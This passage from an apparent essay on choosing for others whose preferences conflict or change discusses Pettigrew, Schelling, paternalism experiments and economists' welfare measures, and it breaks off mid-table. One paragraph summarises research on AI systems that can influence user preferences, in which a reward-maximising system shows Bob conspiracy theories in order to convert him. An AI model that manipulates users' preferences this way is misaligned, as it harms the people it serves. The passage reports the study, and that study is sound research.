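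In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. The conservation job suits her better now, because it leaves her more freedom to direct herself. But she expects police training to make her value conformity more, and the police job would then suit her new values slightly better than the conservation job suits her current ones. To put numbers on this, suppose that she now values the conservation job at 8 and the police job at 3, and that her values would stay the same in conservation. If she joined the police, she would come to value that job at 9. With weight $a$ on her current self and the rest on her future self, conservation is worth 8 and the police are worth

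$$3a + 9(1-a) = 9 - 6a.$$

If the two selves count equally, this is 6, so she should choose conservation. The police would be the better choice only if her current self had less than a sixth of the weight. She can take her future values into account without having to abandon her present ones for a slightly better fit.

The answer depends on the weights, and the philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this limits how useful the theory can be. In Burri (2022), *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, she points out that Pettigrew's account of rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. He also suggests that reasonable weights would favour selves who are more like the person's current self, for example in their memories and values, and would give something to past selves whose sacrifices the person now benefits from. Giving weight to those past selves would sometimes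 give a person reason to honour desires like those Parfit had lost.

Burri tests this advice on Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He now wants to sign, but knows that after he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his current self is closer to him than his retired self.

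Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. The same reasoning implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values, because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can allow this, since he never claimed to list everything that could affect the weights. But a theory that allows either answer gives Fernanda little help in choosing. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

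Perhaps people could use what they want to want to set the weights. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more than he does. Strohmaier (2021), in a review of Pettigrew's book, suggests that such higher-order preferences may deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew first gives them. These preferences might settle some conflicts, but they can also change with age.

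Pettigrew's weights are also awkward for anyone acting on another person's behalf. They favour selves who resemble the current one, so they shift as the person changes. Fernando should sign the agreement today, but when he retires, his retired self will get more weight, and he will have reason to wish he hadn't signed. If Ruth were managing his money, she would need to know which Fernando's weights to use. Using today's would favour his current self again. Equal weights for every year of his life would avoid this, but Fernando might not accept them at any age.

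A helper may also be able to change the preferences she is trying to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings, each made at the time, will convert him if it has more than two steps in which to act. A system that sticks to Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone in this case, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him the theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for such a system and find that each either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many situations the system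 should do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

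## Does inconsistency trouble those who act for others more than those who act for themselves?

People are about as consistent when they give as when they choose for themselves, but giving differs in other ways. Nobody asks Leo to justify buying himself a coffee machine, whereas if Ruth buys it for him, he can fairly complain that he would rather have had the concert tickets. Ruth also knows less about his tastes than he does, and she may have to weigh them against other people's if she has several people to help and limited money. The critic could still reject altruism in particular if one of these differences left it without a definite aim and did not affect self-interest.

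### Can people settle a conflict by choosing?

Leo's preferences among the three presents form a cycle, but if he is in the shop with the money, he can just take the tickets and go home. His choice determines what he will have, but it settles what is best for him only if it changes his preferences. If he still prefers the gym membership to the tickets, he is no better off than if Ruth had bought them. If choosing the tickets makes him prefer them, there is now a best present, but Ruth could achieve the same result by letting him choose.

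A choice may not last long, either. Schelling (1980) describes a smoker who resolves never again to risk orphaning his children with lung cancer. Three hours later he is out looking for an open shop where he can buy cigarettes.

Some changes of mind involve no such conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, compares two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch a film that evening. One makes sure his room has a television, while the other asks for a room without one to stop himself from watching. The first guest considers his later wishes as a parent considers those of several children. The second behaves as if two selves took turns to control him, each with strong views about what the other should do. Schelling thinks such a person has no internal referee and no agreed way to weigh one self against the other. So someone who chooses for himself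 has authority over the conflict only until the other self takes over.

Suppose the smoker gives his cigarettes to a friend and makes her promise not to return them, whatever he says. That evening he demands them back and says he releases her from the promise. She has to choose which of his two requests to follow.

Schelling thinks most cases like this are easy. We usually feel that we owe more to the person who asked for our help, partly because we will have to explain ourselves to him the next day. But Schelling also gives reasons to distrust this feeling. A friend who doesn't smoke may simply prefer clean air. Some people have so little chance of quitting that they would do better to stop trying. Anyone who writes about getting up on time is awake while writing, so the self who would rather stay in bed has no say.

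Schelling's hardest case comes from a film of *Moby Dick*. After the whale severs Captain Ahab's leg, three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. He then noticed that the thanks would come from the self who survived, after the other self had suffered the pain. If you hurt one person to save another, the second person's gratitude doesn't show that you were right.

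Schelling tentatively concludes that he doesn't know whether life is worth an hour of extreme pain. He says he could no more decide this for himself than for two other people. So Ahab faces the same problem as the sailors, and he too is taking a side when he begs them to stop.

Perhaps only a helper has to ask how to weigh a person's conflicting wishes. Schelling imagines a patient who pleads to die every night and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. He suggests that both selves may be authentic, so we would have to deal fairly with two sets of wishes instead of finding out which are real. We could try to do the most good for both selves together, but a critic could say that we have invented this aim, since neither self has it. But self-interest theory gives the patient this aim, since it tells him to do what is best for his life as a whole. Only someone who follows his present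 aims can ignore it, and a helper could serve those present aims instead.

A helper's lack of authority also makes her answerable to the person she helps. If Leo wastes his own money, people will usually say it is his affair, but if Ruth wastes money he gave her to spend on him, she owes him an explanation. This gives her good reason to ask him before she buys anything and to be slow to overrule him, but it doesn't affect whether one present is better for him than another.

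American law, as Schelling described it, mostly avoids judging which of a person's conflicting selves is right. Dr Jekyll could ask an institution to lock him up, but the staff would have to release him when Mr Hyde demanded it. People can make binding contracts with others but not with themselves. Schelling wondered whether the law should enforce some vows, such as a promise to give up smoking. He worried that the wrong self might make the vow first, or that someone who had vowed to quit might learn he was dying and might as well enjoy his cigarettes.

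A friend can reduce the problem by agreeing on a procedure in advance. In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling (1984) advises people to require notice before a relapse and to let themselves withdraw the notice. The smoker's friend could promise to return the cigarettes a day after he asks for them, unless he changes his mind by then. Beshears, Choi and colleagues have proposed regulations on a similar principle, which would let people commit early to their long-run plans. They accept that such rules have social costs, so someone would have to measure whether the rules do more good than harm. These arrangements still favour the person who plans ahead over the person who craves a cigarette, but the planner chooses how much.

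### How much does a helper need to know?

Leo usually knows better than Ruth whether he would enjoy a concert. At most, this advantage shows that altruists will often fail to serve other people's interests, because Leo can know his interest better than Ruth does only if he has a definite one.

The commenter who first made the parity objection also answered this point. He accepted that he might understand his own preferences better than those of someone in Bangladesh who earns two dollars a day. But he thought he could reasonably predict that another twenty dollars would help that person more than it would help him.

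We can ask how much ignorance this difference could outweigh. Suppose that a small sum is worth more to people the less they have, so that its value is the sum divided by their daily income. Twenty dollars is then worth 20/2 = 10 to someone on two dollars a day, but only 20/100 = 0.2 to a donor on a hundred. If p is the chance that the gift helps as the donor expects, and otherwise it does nothing, he does more good by giving it away when

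$$10p > 0.2,$$

which is true whenever p is more than 2 per cent. He can be very unsure about the other person's wants and still have good reason to give.

The result changes if the gift can do harm. Suppose that a failure would be as bad for the recipient as a success would be good. Giving is then better only when

$$10p - 10(1-p) > 0.2,$$

so p has to be more than 51 per cent. A large difference in income can make up for not knowing whether help will work, but it is much less use to someone who doesn't know whether the help will hurt. This is a reason to give cash, which people can spend on what they want, and to be careful with anything that they can't refuse or undo.

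Income also gives Ruth no reason to give money to someone as well off as she is. If she and Leo both live on a hundred dollars a day, twenty dollars is worth 0.2 to each of them, so any doubt about what he wants makes it better for her to keep the money. The commenter likewise concluded that if everyone were about equally well off, it would be best to focus on oneself. That goes too far, because people with the same income can have very different needs. Ruth doesn't need to know much about a neighbour to see that he would benefit if she drove him to hospital.

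Inconsistent preferences don't usually erase such large differences. The person on two dollars a day may have cyclic preferences among rice, school fees and a new roof, but would still rather have any of them than nothing. Her valuations may also be unstable, but if the donor has overestimated the gift's value to her by a factor of three and a half (about the difference that social security digits made to offers for a keyboard), it is still worth about 14 times as much to her as to him. The same error could easily reverse Ruth's choice between tickets and a coffee machine.

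Helpers sometimes know more than the people they help, especially about the consequences of a choice. A doctor may know that a treatment rarely works, and a mechanic may know that a car will soon break down. They can share this knowledge instead of using it to overrule people. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), an experimental study of how policymakers treat people who know more or less than they do, points out that policymakers can give people the information and let them decide.

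Cass Sunstein has proposed that regulators presume people are the best judges of their own welfare, provided that those people are adequately informed and reasonably free from biases. Others who act on people's behalf could adopt the same rule. To apply it, a regulator would look at what people choose when they know the facts, choose actively instead of accepting a default, attend to everything that matters, and aren't giving in to impatience or unrealistic optimism. For example, a man who wants to lose weight may not know how many calories are in his lunches. What he orders after reading the calorie counts is better evidence of what is good for him than what he ordered before.

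Sunstein allows helpers to set the presumption aside if people's choices would give them a life that is bad by any reasonable account. He wants them to do this rarely, because he thinks there are many kinds of good life. He also presents the rule as a practical one that people can accept without agreeing on what welfare is.

The rule would help Ruth if Leo wanted the gym membership only because he thought the gym had a pool. It is less helpful if he knows all the facts, still joins, and then goes home. Ruth would have to decide whether going home is a bias, and Oliver would say she has no right to assume it is. But Leo would face the same difficulty if he applied the rule to himself. He can ask what he would choose if he were better informed and less impatient, but if his answers conflict, he too will need some other way to decide.

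### Do helpers follow other people's wishes or their own?

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how people use the power to restrict other people's choices. They asked 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne to decide which of three payments a later participant would be able to choose. We can call the first group helpers and the later participants recipients. Each payment had one part that the recipient would get that day and another that would arrive six months later. The helpers could remove one or two of the options or leave all three. This was one of the menus, with the share of helpers who removed each option:

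| Option | Today | In six months | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 6% |
| Middle | €3 | €10 | 9% |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 | 32% |

The design ruled out several ordinary reasons for interfering. The helpers' pay did not depend on what they did to the recipients. They could send advice or mark an option as a bad idea, so they didn't need to remove it just to express an opinion. Removing an option also couldn't spare recipients effort or temptation, because each recipient ranked all three options without knowing which remained, then received their highest-ranked option among those the helper had left.

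Across four such menus, helpers removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time and the most patient option 5 per cent of the time. About 38 per cent of helpers never removed anything. Most of those who did seem to have meant well, since in 65 per cent of cases they said the shorter menu was better for the recipient, though in about a quarter they said it was worse.

They do not seem to have been correcting present bias. If they had been, they should have interfered less when every payment was delayed by a week, since nobody could then take money immediately, but they removed options about as often. They did pay some attention to what recipients wanted. In one part of the experiment, they learned whether a recipient was patient or impatient, and whether he was happy about it. They imposed more patience on impatient people who regretted their decisions than on those who were content.

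Ambuehl and colleagues found that when helpers knew nothing about the recipient, the more patient ones imposed stricter limits. Among helpers who removed any options, the most patient let recipients take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, out of a possible €5 or so. Patient helpers also picked more patient options when they had to choose a single payment for the recipient. The helpers behaved as if they wanted other people to live up to their own ideals. Someone who often spends money and regrets it might instead try to protect others from the same mistake, but in that case the less patient helpers would have imposed the stricter limits.

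The same pattern appeared in their political opinions. The participants, who lived in Germany, said whether they would support higher taxes on alcohol and tobacco in Switzerland, where they would not have to pay them. People who binged on alcohol more often were less likely to support the alcohol tax, and smokers were less likely to support the tobacco tax.

The helpers went wrong when they used their own tastes as evidence about strangers, though this can be reasonable, since your tastes show what at least one person wants. Among those who restricted menus, the least patient expected recipients to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient did. Helpers and recipients came from the same pool of participants, so the least and most patient helpers can't both have been right about the average recipient. In the most patient quarter of these helpers, 30 per cent underestimated how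 many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 per cent in the least patient quarter. Telling helpers how other people had chosen did not reduce their tendency to expect others to be like themselves.

Ruth should therefore be suspicious if she runs every morning and thinks a gym membership would be best for Leo. But the experiment is weaker evidence about her than about a stranger with power over other people's options, because she knows Leo and can ask him. The stakes in the experiment were also small, and an option that gives up €9 to get €5 today is unusually hard to defend.

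These results also don't show that the recipients had no welfare for helpers to promote. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on which payments were best for recipients, and they measured errors in predicting what recipients would choose. People also mispredict their own choices, as the hungry employees in Amsterdam may have done when they chose snacks for the following week.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

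Suppose Ruth has one spare concert ticket, and Leo and Maya both want it. Ruth would like to give it to whoever would gain more, so she has to compare Leo's gain with Maya's. Leo doesn't have to make that comparison when he buys a ticket for himself.

Imagine that Leo and Maya each have complete and transitive preferences, not only among presents but also among gambles on them, and that each ranks gambles by their average utility. From Maya's choices, Ruth can work out a utility function u, which represents how much Maya prefers one thing to another, compared with her other preferences. But she could equally well use au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. For a gamble that gives Maya x with probability q and y otherwise, the new average is

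$$q[au(x)+b] + (1-q)[au(y)+b] = a[qu(x) + (1-q)u(y)] + b.$$

This is the old average multiplied by a, plus b. Every gamble keeps its place in the ranking, so the two functions predict the same choices.

The choice of *a* makes no difference to Maya, but it can decide who gets the ticket, just as multiplying the older Leo's points by ten decided whether he should spend his savings. Leo and Maya are both perfectly consistent, but Ruth could not learn which scale to use from any further choice that either of them makes for themselves.

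Schelling reports that most economists think we can't test whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does, or even define what that means. Yet people quickly decide whether to give a ticket to an enthusiast or to someone who merely likes music, and whether to favour extra income for a poor person at a rich person's expense. He concludes that we make these decisions because we have to, and that we can't be making them by comparing utilities.

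The ease of these decisions may also be evidence that we can roughly compare people. Ruth can see that Maya has followed the band for ten years and that Leo had never heard of it until last week. Their choices alone don't fix a common scale, but she may also use what she knows about how alike people are. Economists who allow only choices as evidence will reject this, and they may then have to say that nobody knows whether food benefits a starving man more than someone who has just eaten.

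Even a very rough comparison would often be enough. The twenty-dollar calculation assumed that the same proportional rise in income is worth as much to one person as to another. Suppose the person on two dollars a day gets only a fifth as much from such a rise as the donor would, and the gift has only an even chance of helping. On average, the twenty dollars would still be worth five times as much to her as to him. In the spare ticket example, a much smaller error could change the answer.

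This need for a common scale could leave altruism without a definite aim even where self-interest has one. The problem arises only when an altruist must weigh one person's gain against another's. Ruth doesn't need a common scale to choose a present for Leo alone, and a doctor doesn't need one to prefer a treatment that is better for every patient. An egoist doesn't need to compare himself with other people, though he may need a scale to compare himself at thirty with himself at seventy. The critic could reject altruism towards several people for this reason, but he would have to drop his argument from inconsistency, because consistent preferences would not provide the scale. Ruth's limited authority and knowledge support his case even less, because they make it harder for her to do what is best for Leo but don't affect whether anything is best for him.

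## Can a measure of welfare be built from inconsistent choices?

Leo's preferences among the gym membership, the concert tickets and the coffee machine form a cycle, so Ruth can't buy him the present he ranks highest. But she may know more about his choices than these three comparisons. He would take any of the three over a pair of socks. He may have made some choices many times and others only once, and Ruth may know what he would take if he were offered all three presents at once. Economists have several methods for using such information to judge what is better for someone whose choices conflict. If one of them works, the critic is wrong to claim that people's preferences supply no ranking.

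### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, treat x as better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. What she chooses may depend on the menu, and also on what they call an ancillary condition. This is a feature of the situation that can affect her choice but doesn't matter to someone judging the result, such as the order in which a waiter lists the dishes. Write C(M, d) for the options she would be willing to choose from menu M under condition d. Then x is unambiguously better than y exactly when

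$$y \notin C(M,d)$$

for every menu M that contains both x and y, and every condition d.

This rule's verdicts can't form a cycle. If they could, the rule would be little use. Suppose that x is unambiguously better than y, y than z, and z than x, and offer the person all three at once. She can't choose y because x is available, z because y is, or x because z is, so she would choose nothing. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every finite menu (if they can walk away, that counts as one of the options), so the three verdicts can't all be true. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

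Suppose Leo makes these choices:

| Menu | Leo takes |
|---|---|
| Membership, tickets | Membership |
| Tickets, coffee machine | Tickets |
| Coffee machine, membership | Coffee machine |
| All three | Membership |

He never takes the tickets when he could have the membership, so the membership is unambiguously better than the tickets. He never takes the coffee machine when he could have the tickets, so the tickets are unambiguously better than the coffee machine. But the rule doesn't rank the membership and the coffee machine, because he takes the coffee machine when those are the only two options and the membership when the tickets are also available. Ruth now has a best present, because the membership is the only one of the three that nothing beats.

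The rule also stops the circle of exchanges from seeming to make Leo better off at every step. He gains when Ruth exchanges the coffee machine for the tickets, and the tickets for the membership, but the rule doesn't count it as a gain when she exchanges the membership for the coffee machine. The result is still a little strange, because two improvements lead from the coffee machine to the membership, yet Ruth can't say that the membership is better.

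The result depends on the last row of the table, which shows what Leo takes when offered all three presents. If Ruth knew only what he takes from each pair, the rule would produce the original cycle, and the proof wouldn't help without his choice from all three. If he took the tickets from all three, the tickets would be the only present that no other present beats. If, when offered all three, he would take each of them in some circumstances, the rule would rank none of them.

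Bernheim and Rangel argue for their rule by showing that it makes as many comparisons as any rule can without overruling a choice. If another rule ranks x above y and never overrules a choice, the person must never choose y when x is available. In that case, x is also unambiguously better than y on Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

To apply the rule, we have to decide which features of a situation are ancillary. The same problem arose with Erna, who takes an apple only if it isn't the last one. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if Ruth chooses it for Leo, so colour is part of the option. But if we described an option as "a salad that Leo chose a week ahead", Ruth could never give it to him, because she would be the one choosing. His choices would then be no guide to hers. Bernheim and Rangel therefore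 treat the time of choice as ancillary, and accept that choices made at different times may conflict.

Where context affects what people will pay, the rule gives a range instead of a single value. Bernheim (2016) imagines someone who would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. He concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. A friend who could give her either the object or $2 should give her the object. If the alternative is $6, the friend should give her the money. If it is $4, the rule doesn't determine which to give.

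A single conflicting choice leaves two options unranked. One of Tversky's students chose gamble a over gamble b in 75 per cent of trials, so he must have chosen b in the rest. The rule would not rank the two gambles unless we dismissed those remaining trials as slips. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices, for example when someone confused or manipulated the chooser, but they want a good reason for each exclusion. They also admit that if we considered every conceivable situation, conflicts might be so common that choices would be "essentially useless as a normative guide".

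### Overruling as few choices as possible

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the complete ranking that comes closest to what a person chose, even if it overrules some of those choices. They count how many of the available options a ranking puts above the one the person took. If Leo takes the coffee machine from all three presents, the ranking "membership, tickets, coffee machine" puts two options above his choice, so that choice adds two to its cost. If n(M, a) is the number of times he took a from menu M, the total cost of a ranking R is

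$$\text{cost}(R) = \sum_{(M,a)} n(M,a) \times \big(\text{number of options in } M \text{ that } R \text{ ranks above } a\big).$$

The method selects the ranking with the lowest score. Apesteguia and Ballester use the share of choices instead of the number, but this selects the same ranking.

Suppose Leo has taken the membership over the tickets ten times, the tickets over the coffee machine eight times, and the coffee machine over the membership three times, and has never chosen the other way. There are six possible rankings:

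| Ranking, best first | Cost |
|---|---|
| Membership, tickets, coffee machine | 3 |
| Coffee machine, membership, tickets | 8 |
| Tickets, coffee machine, membership | 10 |
| Membership, coffee machine, tickets | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Tickets, membership, coffee machine | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Coffee machine, tickets, membership | 10 + 8 = 18 |

The ranking that overrules the fewest of his choices puts the membership first and overrules only the three times he took the coffee machine instead. If he had made each choice equally often, the top three rankings in the table would tie, and Ruth would have no reason to prefer one present to another.

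The method ranks the membership above the coffee machine, even though Leo took the machine every time he had to choose between them. It does so only because he faced that choice three times instead of ten, and that number may just reflect what the shops had in stock.

The method is easier to defend if Leo has a true ranking and sometimes makes random mistakes. Suppose that, from menus containing any two given options, he takes the better one more often than the worse one. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that his true ranking then has the lowest swaps index. Any other ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. If we exchange them, the index falls by the number of times he took the better one from menus containing both, and rises by the number of times he took the worse one. So the exchange can't raise the index, and repeating this step eventually gives his true ranking.

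Many models of random error meet this condition, but people who overlook options may not. If the shop keeps the concert tickets behind the counter, Leo may rarely take them even if he likes them best. Lu and Netzer extended the method to shoppers who decide how much of each good to buy. They found that it recovers true preferences in some models, but that the condition it requires fails in others.

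Even when one ranking is the clear winner, the result may depend on very few choices. In the data that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed, one person's choices formed a cycle: they chose the $400 gamble over the $425 gamble in 13 of 20 trials, $425 over $450 in 18 of 20, and $450 over $400 in 12 of 20. The ranking $400, $425, $450 contradicts 7 + 2 + 12 = 21 of these choices, and the ranking $425, $450, $400 contradicts 2 + 8 + 13 = 23, so the first ranking wins. If the person had chosen $425 over $400 in just two more trials, the second ranking would have won, and the $400 gamble would have moved from first place to last.

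The number of better options someone passed over is still a useful measure of how seriously their choices conflict. Apesteguia and Ballester applied it to an experiment in which 128 people aged about 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus. For 70 of them, a single ranking fitted every choice. One of the others would have been consistent without two of their choices, but in those two they passed over five better options. Another made three inconsistent choices but passed over only three better options.

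This method can also contradict Bernheim and Rangel's. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, adapted to 100 of Leo's choices, he takes the membership over the tickets 49 times and the tickets over the coffee machine 49 times. He also takes the coffee machine over the membership once, and the tickets once when all three are on offer. The ranking that fits these choices best is membership, tickets, coffee machine, which conflicts with only two of them. But Leo never takes the membership when he could have the coffee machine, so on Bernheim and Rangel's rule the coffee machine is better than the membership. By the same rule, the tickets are better than the coffee machine, and nothing is better than the tickets. Ruth should therefore buy the membership by this method and the tickets by Bernheim and Rangel's. Overruling the two unusual choices makes sense if they were slips, but not if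 Leo really does want something different when the coffee machine is on offer.

### Comparisons that fit all the others

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, also assumes that a person has a true ranking and makes mistakes, but uses a method that doesn't depend on how often she makes each choice. It starts from her choices between pairs and keeps a comparison only if it agrees with her comparisons with every other option. If ≽ describes her choices between pairs, the method ranks x at least as high as y when, for every option w,

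$$w \succcurlyeq x \text{ implies } w \succcurlyeq y, \quad \text{and} \quad y \succcurlyeq w \text{ implies } x \succcurlyeq w.$$

The judgement that x is at least as good as y belongs to the transitive core if and only if it meets two conditions. Anything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and x must be at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as.

None of the comparisons in Leo's cycle passes. He takes the membership over the tickets, but that comparison fails because he takes the coffee machine over the membership and not over the tickets. The other two fail in the same way. Suppose we add a weekend in Lisbon, which he likes more than any of these presents, and a pair of socks, which he likes less. Every comparison involving Lisbon or the socks then passes. Ruth should book the weekend if she can afford it, and she should never buy the socks if she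 can afford one of the other presents. But she still can't tell which of the three original presents is best.

Nishimura proves that this is the only method that satisfies six conditions. Two of them are that the method must never infer a preference that contradicts what the person chose, and that renaming the options must make no difference. Because the result must also be transitive, no such method can settle a pure cycle from choices between pairs. Each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so if the method ranked the membership above the tickets, it would also have to rank the tickets above the coffee machine. Transitivity would then require it to rank the membership above the coffee machine, which is the opposite of what Leo chose.

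The method works much better when a person can't perceive small differences. Suppose the drinker of the thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, can taste only differences of more than 100 grains. She can't tell the cup with one grain from either the unsweetened cup or the cup with 101 grains, but she can tell those two apart and prefers the unsweetened one. The method therefore ranks the unsweetened cup above the cup with one grain. Every other pair of neighbours differs in a similar way, so the method recovers her complete ranking from her choices, even though she can't taste the difference between one cup and the next.

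A single odd choice can make Nishimura's method drop most comparisons, though. Suppose Leo compares five hotels in pairs and always picks the more comfortable one, except that he picks the least comfortable of the five over the most comfortable. The method then drops every comparison involving either of those two hotels. Only three of the ten comparisons survive, although Leo may have made only one mistake. If he had chosen once from each pair, Apesteguia and Ballester's method would just overrule the odd choice.

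### Correcting people's mistakes

The methods described so far can work from choices alone. Many behavioural economists also use psychology to judge which choices were mistakes. They then reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) describes how Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker build a measure of welfare from inconsistent choices. They start from a psychological theory on which people give extra weight to losses and give some probabilities more or less weight than they should. They use a person's choices to estimate how he values the outcomes, and then work out what he would choose if he weighed losses and probabilities correctly. Economists who measure Leo's welfare by his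 long-run view do something similar when they remove the extra weight he gives to today.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that it is sometimes reasonable to treat a choice as a mistake. Energy companies often sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and people often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less, so choosing a more expensive tariff is a mistake. But when two choices conflict, we may have nothing like a price by which to judge which is mistaken.

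Infante and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and could sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, but the median value of a mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. An economist who thinks that people give losses too much weight will say that the mug is worth $3.12. Another might think that people appreciate a mug properly only when they own it, and say $7.12. Infante and colleagues argue that the inconsistency doesn't show which value is irrational.

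They also discuss a well-known puzzle about risk. Many people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But many of the same people would rather have a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 than an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. If u is the utility of each prize, nothing has a utility of 0, and people rank gambles by their average utility, the first preference means that

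$$u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000) + 0.89\,u(500{,}000).$$

Taking 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000),$$

which is the opposite of the second preference. Someone who thinks that people ought to maximise average utility has to call one of the two choices a mistake, but the theory doesn't say which.

Asking people to correct themselves would not always remove the inconsistency, since many participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment left such conflicts unresolved.

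Infante and colleagues raise the more basic objection that purification treats a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that gets in the way of satisfying them. Economists explain in detail how the shell works, for example how hunger draws a person's attention to a chocolate bar, but they assume the inner agent is rational without giving a psychological account of it.

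Sugden develops this objection in a later book, and Thoma sets out his arguments. He points out that the same psychology explains both of a person's conflicting choices. A cafeteria customer may take cake when it is at eye level and fruit when the fruit is. Her attention explains both choices, so we don't need to suppose that one came from a rational self and the other from interference. Sugden also thinks that even someone with perfect information, reasoning and self-control might choose differently in different contexts, because reason may not settle how much health should count against taste. If so, correcting all of a person's errors might not make her preferences consistent.

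Hausman has defended purification in reply to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden. In *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent if we think of rationality as structural rather than procedural. Roughly, structural rationality is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, and procedural rationality is about how she reasons. We could then use consistency as a standard for judging Leo's preferences without supposing that part of him already meets it. This may answer the psychological objection, but Ruth still couldn't use this standard to decide what to buy, because reversing any one comparison in Leo's cycle would make his preferences fit together.

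### Are there true preferences to recover?

Thoma thinks that anyone who looks for a person's true preferences faces a dilemma. If these are real mental states that the person fails to act on, then people who make inconsistent choices must always be acting against their own better judgement. This is implausible, because many people who make the two choices between gambles are quite happy with both. If true preferences are instead the ones the person would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with what matters to the person now. Thoma imagines that she would have no more desire to read if she knew everything anyone could tell her, but that doesn't mean reading is of no interest to her as she is.

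Thoma's solution is to start with what people want from their options instead of how they rank them. A cafeteria customer may want her snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty. She combines these desires into a preference only when she has to choose, and she may combine them badly, for instance by avoiding the mince pie because she wrongly thinks it contains meat. We can call that a mistake by her own standards without supposing she has a hidden ranking of snacks.

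Her desires may also not settle which option is best for her. Suppose one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is cheap and healthy but bland. If she has no precise view about how much taste she would give up for health, there may be no fact about which snack is best for her. An economist who gives her a complete ranking anyway makes her desires look more precise than they are. Even if there is a fact, the economist may not be able to discover it from her choices alone.

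This is why Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which Sugden had rejected along with purification. If the customer takes whichever snack is at eye level, each choice may be a reasonable way of balancing her desires, so the rule rightly leaves those snacks unranked. But if she never chooses liquorice, wherever it is placed, this suggests that every reasonable balance of her desires ranks the other snacks above it. This defence does not depend on assuming that her consistent choices come from a rational self and her inconsistent choices from somewhere else.

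Bernheim had already reinterpreted the rule in much the same way. He calls "true preferences" a fiction that may be useful in models but that we shouldn't take literally. At any moment, he might be worried about money, pleased with his work and bothered by a mosquito bite, without an overall sense of how well his life is going. He combines these feelings only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and he may weight them differently on different occasions.

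Bernheim still thinks that some choices are mistakes. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has forgotten what is in the yellow box and chooses it because she thinks it contains bananas. We can disregard her choice without questioning her taste in fruit, because she misunderstood what she would get. He thinks this avoids the circular reasoning of economists who identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes.

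He therefore sets a higher standard for overruling a choice than most purifiers do. An economist has to show that the person misunderstood her options and, according to Thoma, that she would have chosen differently if she had understood them. By this standard, an economist can't overrule Leo's preference for going home from the gym if Leo knows exactly what exercise would do for him.

The defence is convincing where it leaves options unranked, but less so where it ranks them. Suppose a customer avoids the mince pie wherever the cafeteria puts it, and nobody knows that she has misunderstood what is in it. Her choices never conflict, so the rule ranks every snack she takes instead above the pie, even if the pie would suit her better. Consistent choices are evidence of what serves someone's desires only if she understands her options. Thoma and Bernheim both accept this, and they presume that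 people understand their options unless there is good evidence otherwise. That is an assumption about how people decide, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can derive such assumptions from behaviour alone.

### What do the methods assume, and how often do they give no answer?

| Method | What it assumes | When it leaves two options unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Choices are a good guide unless there is evidence of a mistake | The person would choose either one in some circumstances when both are available |
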